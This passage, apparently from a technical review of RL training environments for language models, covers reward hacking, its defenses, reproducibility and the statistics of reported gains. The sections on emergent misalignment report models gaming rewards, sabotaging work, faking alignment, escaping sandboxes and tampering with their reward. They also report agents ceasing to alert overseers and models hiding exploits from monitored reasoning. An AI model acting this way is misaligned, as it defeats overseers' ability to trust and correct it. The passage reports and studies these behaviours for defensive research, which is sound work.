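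This kind of maintenance is difficult even for a large company. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to hacking the most important quality of an environment, and one said that achieving it takes "many many iterations". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that new environments arrived faster than the company could check them. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for flaws, including reward hacking and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

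### Whether hacking spreads to other behavior

A model that learns to cheat in training might also behave badly elsewhere. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for narrow training that leads to harmful behavior on unrelated tasks. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers told a model about possible hacks, in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, and then trained it in real coding environments from the company's training program. After learning to hack, the model also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' goals.

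Three remedies reduced this spread: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training with human feedback, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits or requests the hack. The idea behind inoculation prompting is that a model that hacks with permission is not learning to disobey.

Outside researchers have reproduced reward hacking more reliably than its spread to other misaligned behavior. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom described experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most settings. When information about the hacks came only from synthetic documents, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS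 models did not.

The highest misalignment score after training on documents alone was 12.8%, for an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. This score is an average that depends heavily on one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. Its rates on the other three published tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. The average also appears to count two discarded tests as zeros, since the four published rates average 19.3%. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, so hacking can't account for all of the effect.

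In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments that allowed hacking. Both models also hacked in new environments with a different structure, but they did not show the extreme misalignment seen in the 2025 experiment. Golechha and colleagues had suggested that training on a greater variety of hacks might produce more misalignment, but this result suggests that variety alone may not be enough.

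Anthropic reported stronger effects in August 2026. It deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It did so more than the same model before this training and more than several public Claude models. The experiment shows what a high concentration of flawed environments can do to a large model, but not how many a normal training run can include without these effects. Because the model and the environments are private, outsiders can't determine why the effect was stronger than in the open experiments.

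Avalon-M1's training changed the agents' behavior toward human overseers in a different way. Zarov and colleagues tested ten checkpoints in three simulated scenarios, with 30 runs of each scenario per checkpoint:

| Scenario | What the researchers measured | Step 50 | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents could take control from humans | Runs in which an agent reported a concern to an inspector | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 |
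| Other agents proposed a cyberattack | Runs in which an agent told the evaluation team | 77% | 0–3% from step 150 |
| A manager wanted a false safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 53% at step 200 |

The agents almost always refused to take part in the harmful action. Reporting fell and stayed low in the first two scenarios, but largely recovered in the third. The researchers haven't tested whether reporting fell because it wasn't rewarded. The experiments also don't show that reward hacking caused the drop, although the audit found plenty of it in the same training run.

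### Comparing the defenses

**Withheld tests** keep a model from writing a solution that fits only the cases it can see. This protection fails if the feedback reveals what the tests contain, as it did in many of the Avalon-M1 environments, or if the model can predict the tests from public examples. Generating new cases for each submission protects better. Withholding a test doesn't stop it from accepting wrong patches, so tests with that flaw need the checks described in the previous section.

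**Grading in a separate sandbox** protects the grader from changes the model made to its own workspace, but it doesn't detect a table of answers or copied code in the submitted program. Zarov and colleagues therefore considered isolation insufficient. They kept reference answers on a server outside the sandbox, added hidden tests only for grading, and compared important files with a record made at the start. They decided against running submissions on that server because the submissions could have accessed the answers.

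**Monitoring** can catch unexpected hacks, but using the monitor's output as a reward is risky. Suppose a monitor detects nine of every ten exploits in the earlier example, and the software gives those attempts a reward of 0. Rewarded exploits would then make up 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%. This mainly slows the spread of exploits if the monitor's misses are random, but if it always misses one kind, training reinforces that kind. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* cites earlier work in which training against a monitor sometimes produced honest behavior and sometimes produced behavior that evaded the monitor.

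*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected hacks with inoculation prompting in two environments, one for coding and one for medical conversations. The best methods performed about as well as training without the flaw that made hacking possible.

A monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning will miss some hacks. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model left out of its reasoning about a third of the knowledge of exploits that it revealed when asked directly. Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a stronger KL penalty sometimes used hacks that they never mentioned in their reasoning. They compared only a few runs, so the penalty may not be the cause.

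**Changed instructions** are the easiest defense to apply, but the least predictable. In Roth and colleagues' games, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate for every model, but not to zero. During training, forbidding a hack can make it emerge sooner. In the "silver" experiment, hacking took off at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals, compared with step 64 without this instruction. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. The instruction may have made related words more likely by mentioning metals, which might not happen with a larger model or a more complex hack.

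Inoculation prompting worked in Anthropic's 2025 experiment. Anthropic has also reported that a model trained on demonstrations of test hacking did not learn to hack when the training prompts had asked for hacking. However, Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions with one Olmo model, which learned to hack with all of them. It learned fastest when the prompt asked for hacks, and its highest misalignment rates on two of the tests came with inoculation prompts. Even when inoculation limits how far the hacking spreads, it leaves the flawed reward in place, so the model may still get little practice at the intended task.

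When hacking appears during a run, repairing the environment and continuing from the same weights may not be enough, as the rapid return of hacking in Beigi and colleagues' experiment suggests. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company went back to a checkpoint from before this behavior and changed the environments. Choosing the checkpoint is difficult because the model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment could explain how to exploit the grader about 60 steps before sustained hacking began.

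## Making a training run repeatable

Many results so far come from only one or a few training runs, so other teams have good reason to repeat them. They may try to reproduce the outputs token for token, or aim for a similar learning curve, in which the score rises at about the same rate to about the same level. Or they may do their own run to check whether it supports the same conclusion, for example that partial credit speeds up learning.

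A repeat can succeed in one sense and fail in another. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 grade-school math problems at three levels of server traffic. They turned off random sampling, so the model always chose its most probable token. The text of the solution still changed on 790 problems, and the final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a conclusion based only on the score would have been the same each time. Conversely, two runs with identical outputs are no better evidence than one, because the chance effects of sampling and task order are the same in both.

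A shared environment mainly helps another team test the same conclusion. If both teams use the same tasks and grader, they can rule out two common reasons for disagreement. Getting identical outputs or similar training curves also depends on the harness, hardware and training software. Sharing an environment can also hide mistakes. If two teams train on the original SWE-Gym, their results may agree because both used its faulty tests.

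### Tasks and software that change

A collection of tasks can change while keeping its name. Prime Intellect's checks removed more than half of Multi-SWE's training tasks, so one team that trained "on Multi-SWE" may have used twice as many tasks as another. Teams can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the list of tasks with its *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Container images should also be identified by their hash, called a digest, because a label such as "calendar-lib:latest" can point to a different image next month.

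Software outside the sandbox changes too. Verma used speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. With the same two models but a later version of the SGLang inference software, the share of accepted tokens fell from about 28% to 0.05%, with no error message. This should mostly just slow generation, since the main model still decides which tokens to accept. Verma couldn't prove that the new version caused the drop, because part of the original launch command was missing.

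The maintainers of AutoAWQ, a library for compressing models, stopped supporting it, and it no longer worked with current versions of the packages used with it. The package versions listed for a training run may therefore be impossible to install a year later. Saving an image of all the training software is safer, although the image still needs compatible hardware.

### Tests and searches that use the network

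A test that contacts a website can fail because the site is slow, has moved or returns something new. This problem can be small. Prime Intellect had to remove only about 1% of the tasks in R2E-Gym, for all reasons combined. The model's access to the network can matter much more. In one coding collection used for Avalon-M1, agents that downloaded the project or its fix earned more than ten times the average reward of the rest. Two teams with different network rules could therefore get very different results from the same tasks.

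Developers can avoid most of these differences by installing everything in the image and turning off network access during grading. If the model needs access while it works, they can publish a list of permitted addresses. They should also set the sandbox's clock to a fixed date, since a calendar test that uses today's date might fail only on February 29.

Live web search is harder to control. Rankings change, pages disappear, and new pages may contain the answer to a benchmark question. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with 100,195 fixed documents, so another team can search the same material. Scores still depend heavily on the search method. In the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70.1% with a search that used a neural network to compare meanings. Teams therefore need to report the name and version of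 the search tool as well as the documents.

A fixed collection gives the model no practice with dead links or recent news, so a developer who wants those skills may still prefer the live web. If the developer saves every search result, others can check the old rollouts, but they can't repeat the training, because a policy that differs even slightly will soon search for something nobody saved.

### The harness

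The harness determines what the model sees and how long it can work, so the same task can be a different problem under a different harness. In Verma's search experiment, for example, a higher turn limit raised scores on multi-step questions by about 15 points.

The harness's *chat template* adds the markers that separate instructions, replies and tool results. If training and evaluation use different templates, the model receives text in an unfamiliar format and may score badly without any error message. Verma recommends storing a hash of the formatted text, because templates with the same name can produce different text. To repeat the run, another team also needs the harness code, the tool descriptions, the limits on turns and context, and the rule for shortening old messages.

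### Judges and simulated users behind a service

Many environments use a model on another company's servers to judge answers or play a simulated customer. Such a model may answer the same request differently even when the seed is fixed. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) sent a hosted model the same request 50 times with the same seed, asking for a program that simulates a block-stacking game. The first three programs all differed, and 18 of the 50 (36%) matched the real game in all 423,360 combinations of state and action.

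With a different seed each time, 14 of 25 programs (56%) were exact. The difference between 36% and 56% could be chance, but using a fixed seed clearly did not guarantee the same reply. The requests went through OpenRouter, which can send them to different hosts, and this may have caused some of the variation.

A judge that answers only yes or no probably varies less than a model writing a program. But a single changed verdict can reverse the training signal for an attempt, as can an incorrect score of zero after a sandbox crash.

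The company may also replace the model, and setting a seed can't restore the old one. This may change the results, since the simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment differed in how easy they made the agent's tasks.

A training run is easier to repeat if its judge has downloadable weights, because a second team can run exactly the same version. If only a hosted judge is good enough, the developer can request a dated version, save all its replies and have it regrade a fixed set of a few hundred answers each week. A shift in those grades would show that the judge had changed.

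### Random seeds

A seed is the starting number for a program that generates random-looking values. Those values determine the task order and which token the model writes when several are plausible. A different token can lead to a different reward and then a different update, which affects every later rollout. When Huang and colleagues trained their smallest summarization model with four seeds, two runs showed severe over-optimization.

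Developers should record a seed for each source of randomness. For evaluation, Six and colleagues reset the random generators before every episode, so all the methods they compared started from the same positions. This makes a comparison fairer even when a hosted model's replies vary.

However, a seed doesn't determine the result of a long run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the pretraining of a model with 1 billion parameters twice. Both reruns used the original seed, exactly the same starting weights and the same order of data. The researchers then gave every model the same safety training and measured how often it answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals. They calculated how closely these rates matched between models, correcting for sampling noise:

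| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run, with different seeds for safety training | 0.985 |
| The pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.814 |

Using the same seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between separate runs and copies of one run. Different equipment explains little of this, since the two reruns used the same hardware and software and their correlation was still only 0.851. The experiment covers pretraining, but small differences can probably grow more in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data.

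### Arithmetic that depends on server traffic

These reruns diverged because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the total. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* notes that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). For example, BF16, a number format common in training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, which brings the total to 258. Processors usually keep running totals more precisely than this, but a tiny difference can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked.

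The order varies because a server handles many requests together, in a *batch*, and the batch size partly determines which *kernels* (small programs for the graphics processor) it uses. The same request can therefore be computed differently when the server is busy. Thinking Machines Lab, in a 2025 article quoted by the software developer Willison, identified this varying load as the main reason hosted models give different replies to the same request. The varying load also affects models that run on ordinary processors.

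Training software also causes differences between runs. Hu, Huang and colleagues report in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* that two runs of the verl framework with identical settings can produce different reward curves because of kernels, batching and request scheduling. Scheduling matters most when training and generation overlap. Senghaas and colleagues updated the weights during rollouts, so the speed of a sandbox could determine which version of the policy generated the next token. To repeat such a run exactly, a team would have to make the trainer wait for all rollouts or reproduce the original timing.

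The number of processors also affects repeatability, because a large model often has to be split across several of them and the split changes how the software groups its sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes kernels that add numbers in the same tree-shaped order regardless of how many processors share the work. Without a method like this, a team with four processors can't exactly repeat a run that used eight.

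### What identical outputs cost

The main remedy is *batch-invariant* kernels, which add a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used them to get identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. The early version of these kernels had an overhead of 61.5%. LMSYS reduced this to 34.35%, according to its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which also reports two reinforcement-learning runs of Qwen3-8B with identical curves.

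The slowdown can be much greater with larger models and heavy traffic. In Xin and colleagues' tests on four graphics processors, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard settings. The corresponding mode in vLLM, another inference program, took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Some of the highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than they could answer them, so the delay kept growing.

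Several newer methods try to keep the faster kernels. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, prevents batch size from affecting which kernel is used. Averaged over the workloads, its median time per token was 8% to 11% higher than with standard settings. Detent's settings need tuning for the expected traffic, and one test took more than four times as long with settings meant for a different workload. *CoRun* (2026) fills batches to fixed sizes and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

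*LLM-42* (2026) addresses a different problem, in which a single request that needs identical outputs forces a whole batch onto slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one example. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, checks only the requests that need identical outputs, and redoes any tokens that don't match. In Xin and colleagues' comparison under live traffic, it was slower than Detent even when only 2% of requests needed identical outputs.

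Exact repetition is worth the extra computing time when it helps find the cause of a crash or confirm that a code change had no side effects. To support a research claim, it may be better to use that time for a run with another seed.

### When the rollout engine and the trainer disagree

Differences in arithmetic can also ruin a run. Most developers generate rollouts with one program, the rollout engine, and update the weights with another, the trainer. Both load the same weights, but they often assign different probabilities to the same token. One reason is that the rollout engine writes a text token by token, while the trainer processes it all at once, so the two programs group their sums differently. This *training-inference mismatch* means the trainer learns from text written by a slightly different policy.

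The difference between the rollout engine's and the trainer's probabilities is tiny for most tokens and large for a few. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments with ordinary software, the two probabilities matched exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens, depending on the training step. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens to which the rollout engine gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave one as low as 0.01, although the average difference for other tokens in the same text was about 0.001.

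*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this mismatch affects *mixture-of-experts* models most. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small rounding difference can send a token to a different subnetwork, and the effect then spreads through all later layers.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduced VeXact, a rollout engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, to measure the damage a mismatch causes. The researchers compared it with vLLM on mathematics problems, and Xin and colleagues made a similar comparison with Detent. The table includes REINFORCE, an older and simpler training method than GRPO.

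| Model and method | Training reward with matching probabilities | Training reward with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, REINFORCE (VeXact) | Rose to 0.753 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO (VeXact) | Stayed around 0.93 | Fell from 0.87 to almost 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO (Detent) | Reached 0.843 | Fell from 0.733 to 0.436 |

In the Detent comparison, the collapse with ordinary software affected the training reward and also cut the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 29.2% to 8.5%. All three comparisons use mathematics and settings prone to collapse, so they don't show how often the problem ruins other kinds of training.

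GRPO uses the probability each token had when the model generated it. The trainer can recalculate this probability or use the rollout engine's value, and the Qwen3-1.7B model deteriorated either way. Recalculating treats the text as if the trainer's version of the policy had generated it, when the engine's version did. Using the engine's value avoids that mistake, but the update still improves the trainer's version, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine. In a short test, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, for example falling after a good result, compared with none with VeXact.

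The usual warning sign, a rise in measured KL divergence, can also be missing. When the trainer recalculated the probabilities, the KL divergence stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling, so it makes sense to record the difference between the two programs' probabilities directly.

Making the programs match removes the cause. With Detent, a training step for Llama-3.1-8B took at most 4% longer per generated token than with ordinary software. In the run that would otherwise have collapsed, the extra time was 18%. Other developers reduce the mismatch by using FP16, which is more precise than BF16, or by making the trainer use the same subnetworks as the rollout engine.

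A developer who keeps ordinary software can correct the update. If the trainer gives a token probability p and the rollout engine gave it q, the correction multiplies the token's part of the update by

k = p / q

A token with p = 0.4 and q = 0.01 would then count forty times, so a few such tokens could dominate an update. Most methods therefore limit k to a fixed maximum. Yu and colleagues show that this limit treats tokens unevenly, by rewriting the ratio as

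k = p + (1 − p)d

where d is the trainer's odds for the token, p/(1 − p), divided by the engine's odds, q/(1 − q). When d is 2, k is 1.9 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99. A maximum of 2 for k would allow d to reach about 2.1 for the uncertain token and 101 for the confident one. Yu and colleagues limit d instead. Their method had the highest average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

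In the VeXact experiments, the best correction limited k for individual tokens and discarded whole rollouts with too much total mismatch. Its results came close to those with matching probabilities. This correction takes fewer resources than changing the kernels, but it discards some useful rollouts, and the limits are hard to set without a matching run for comparison.

Any change that speeds up the rollout engine can make the mismatch worse. Verma tests such changes by running the same text through the old and new versions and calculating the KL divergence between their predictions, with a limit of 0.05 per token. Storing the engine's intermediate results in an 8-bit format gave a divergence of 7.61, and the most likely token differed at about 40% of positions. Because this test uses an average, it could miss a few extreme tokens like those in *LongCat-Next*, so the largest difference is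 worth recording too.

### A run record for a second team

Verma attaches a file called a manifest to every saved model and every reported score. It identifies the model, software, training settings, seeds, dataset and evaluation script, but it has no fields for the sandbox, the harness or a judge. A fuller record for the calendar-repair environment might look like this:

```
claim:          GRPO raises the pass rate on 200 held-out repair tasks
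model:          Qwen3-14B <commit>; tokenizer <hash>; finished chat text <hash>
tasks:          calendar-repair 1.3; list <hash>; excluded tasks, with reasons
images:         <digest of each image>
network, clock: closed during attempts and grading; 2026-11-01
grader:         <commit>; hidden tests <hash>
special cases:  turn limit: run the tests; sandbox failure: leave out of group
harness:        <commit>; tools <hash>; 200 turns; 64,000 tokens; no summaries
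judge, user:    none (otherwise model version, prompt, settings, saved replies)
training:       GRPO; 64 tasks x 8 attempts; 300 steps; learning rate 0.000001
advantage:      divided by standard deviation (squares averaged over 8)
loss average:   over all tokens in the batch
KL penalty:     in the reward; mean log ratio; coefficient 0.001
seeds:          0, 1, 2; used for sampling and task order
software:       <digest of training image>; driver version; full launch command
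hardware:       8 H100s; rollout model split over 4; BF16
mismatch:       mean and largest difference at every step
results:        evaluation script <hash>; score for each task, seed and checkpoint
files:          rollouts with final code changes; checkpoints; logs of failed runs
```

Some less obvious lines can change a result considerably. The "loss average" line determines how much long rollouts count. If the trainer averages over all tokens in the batch, a rollout of 10,000 tokens has ten times the weight of one with 1,000. If it averages within each rollout first, the two count equally. Papers can describe either version as GRPO.

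The launch command matters for exact repetition because some settings exist nowhere else. *Reproducibility*, a guide for slime, another training framework, lists options for deterministic text generation and training, and three environment variables, including one that fixes how the processors combine their results.

The record should describe what ran, which may differ from the plan. Verma planned one experiment with NVFP4, a compressed number format, but the available processors could not run it. The run used NF4 instead, but its files kept the NVFP4 label. Software that writes the record can avoid this error by reading the format from the loaded model rather than copying it from the settings file.

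With this record, a second team can start with the cheapest checks:

1. Run the grader on the saved code changes. This needs no graphics processors, and the rewards should match exactly. If they don't, the likely causes are the images, the tests or the clock.
2. Evaluate the final checkpoint with the recorded harness. A difference larger than normal sampling variation suggests a problem with the harness or the rollout engine.
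3. Continue training from an early checkpoint for a few steps, and compare the rewards, response lengths and mismatch with the original logs.
4. Train from the beginning with new seeds to see whether the claim holds.

The first three checks can locate a fault before a full run starts, but only the last one tests the claim with new evidence.

### What outsiders can check when the environment is private

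If a company keeps its environment private but releases the trained weights, outsiders can measure the model's skill on public tasks but can't tell whether the environment produced it, since the company may also have changed the training data or the algorithm. Releasing the starting weights and the training code would let outsiders try the same method in a public environment, which would test the method but not the private tasks.

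The company can also publish hashes of its tasks, graders and run record along with its results. The hashes don't reveal the tasks, but an auditor with confidential access can later use them to confirm that nobody has changed the files. That auditor could also regrade a random sample of rollouts. If the company used a deterministic engine, the auditor could regenerate some of them on the same hardware with the same settings and compare every token.

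Outsiders who can reach a model only through an ordinary hosted service can't make an exact comparison, but they may be able to tell whether it is still the same model. Chang and colleagues used a model's refusal rates on 50 random prompts to identify its pretraining run among 75 candidates, and they were right 98% of the time, even after safety training with a different seed. Those models had only 1 billion parameters and shared one safety-training method, so the test may work less well on commercial models.

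None of this shows how many private tasks have faulty graders. A company could let outsiders estimate that by publishing a hash of its full task list, then releasing 100 tasks that someone else picks at random. If ten of them had faulty graders, the rate across the full list would probably be between 6% and 17%. The company would have to retire those 100 tasks, which would cost it $20,000 to $200,000 at the usual prices given earlier.

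## Judging whether a reported gain is real and carries over

A carefully recorded training run can still owe its result to luck. Suppose a team trains three models with each of two methods and finds that the new method scores 2.4 points higher on average. If the scores for each method have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

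√(2²/3 + 2²/3) ≈ 1.6 points

The standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone moves the difference. The gain is only about 1.5 times the standard error. With so few runs, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in five, so the gain is weak evidence by itself. Training on the audited SWE-Gym tasks also raised the score on one benchmark by 2.4 points, but that result is more convincing because the score on a second benchmark rose by a similar amount.

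### How much scores vary between seeds

In some experiments, scores vary little between seeds. *WinDOM* (2026) describes three GRPO runs that trained a small model to find items on a computer screen. The runs started from the same checkpoint and differed only in their seed. The best and worst scores were 0.9 points apart on tasks like those in training, and 0.6 and 0.4 points apart on two public benchmarks.

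*QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.7 points over three seeds for a method that shortens a model's answers. The method scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than GRPO, a difference the paper acknowledges is within the noise. The answers became 27% shorter for one model and 49% shorter for another, reductions much larger than the variation between seeds.

In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the standard deviations are similar, at 0.4 to 0.6 points, but the gain is large enough to distinguish from noise. VEPO, a variant of GRPO, beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six comparisons, three for each of two model sizes. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, which removes much of the noise from testing. Using the same three seeds for both methods also helped, because the gain varied less from seed to seed than the scores did.

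Other experiments vary far more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. One configuration, repeated with three seeds, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had tested, and they withdrew five conclusions. These were supervised runs, so reinforcement learning may vary less or more. Three runs are also too few to estimate the variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

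Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate how many runs each method needs with the formula

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true gain. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the gain. With their own σ of 4.4, a gain of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per method and a gain of 3.2 points about 40. The same formula gives these numbers for other cases:

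| Standard deviation between seeds | Runs per method for a 1-point gain | For a 2-point gain | For a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 84 | 21 | 4 |
| 4.4 | 407 | 102 | 17 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic because the formula assumes the team already knows σ, which it can learn only from repeated runs. Verma gives somewhat lower requirements for an 80% chance of detecting a gain when the standard deviation is 5 points: 16 runs for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2 points.

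Few groups can afford dozens of runs, so many published gains of one or two points remain uncertain. Reporting only the best run also inflates the score. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above the average.

A confidence interval doesn't always help, because many show only how much the score might change with different test questions, not how much it might change if the team trained the model again. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, the usual margin for 1,000 questions was 3.4 points, about half the effect of changing the seed.

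### Why random rewards can raise a score

A gain can also be real and repeatable but have little to do with the environment. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems but with different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
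|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (each attempt had a 50% chance) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A researcher who had tested only the correct reward might have credited it with all 29 points, but training could produce most of that gain without any information about which answers were right.

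The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. They also did little for Qwen on the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems are newer than the model's training data. The weak and random rewards changed that score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and the correct reward did clearly better.

Part of the explanation is that the Qwen model already tended to write Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with random rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a complete switch to code would have raised the total from 49.4% to 60.9%, so the change of style can account for at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points.

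Random rewards change the style even though they should push each habit up as often as down. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because its probability would exceed 1, so clipping restricts only its decreases. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping restricts both increases and decreases. As a result, random rewards can gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

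Other researchers suspect contamination. *Checking the Checkers* describes a test in which models had to complete the text of each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and a Llama model 3.8%. Random rewards might therefore bring out memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this with newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that wrong rewards also helped the newer Qwen3-8B, but not Llama or OLMo, and attributes the gain to memorized answers.

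Contamination can't be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, and with an OLMo model. They compared two checkpoints of the model, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on selected, task-focused text. Both checkpoints learned from exactly the same saved attempts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

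| Checkpoint that wrote the attempts | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so its advantage can't come only from writing better attempts. This is evidence against the idea that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

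The table also shows that a best run can be misleading, since the 80% result comes from a group that averaged only 18%. Mao and colleagues emphasize the best runs because they want to know what training can bring out of a model, but someone who trains a model once should expect a result closer to the average.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. The training contained no mathematics to learn from, so it evidently strengthened a way of responding to mathematics prompts.

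Researchers still dispute the mechanisms. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced performance. The need to test a new reward or environment on more than one model family is less disputed.

The starting score needs the same scrutiny as the final one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that, without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. If a team tests the starting model with a poor prompt, it may mistake the trained model's better handling of that prompt for better mathematics.

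A run with random rewards makes a good control. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one when they applied reinforcement learning to their Greek model. With real rewards, the share of answers in the wrong format fell from 24% to 2.5%. Random rewards brought no improvement, so the real rewards caused the drop.

### What reinforcement learning adds to supervised training

Many papers compare a model after reinforcement learning with a base model that has had no training on the task. If the developer could also have used worked examples, supervised fine-tuning is the more useful comparison. Sagtani and Garg (2026) made this comparison in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

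They built an environment in which a model diagnoses faulty AI training jobs from settings and logs. A program grades the diagnosis, the intermediate calculations and the corrected settings, with partial credit for each. An early version leaked its answers so badly that a keyword search scored 100%. After repairs, the same search scored 29.6%. The researchers then trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 1,200 tasks:

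| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and variations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

Supervised training added more than 50 points. On the types of task chosen for the main analysis, GRPO then added 0.22 points on the hard set (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the unfamiliar set (95% interval 0.02 to 0.68). Sagtani and Garg call the second gain "modest but measurable". Even that may overstate the gain, because the interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and the researchers trained with one seed. Even in the experiments where results varied little between seeds, the standard deviations were 0.4 to 0.7 points.

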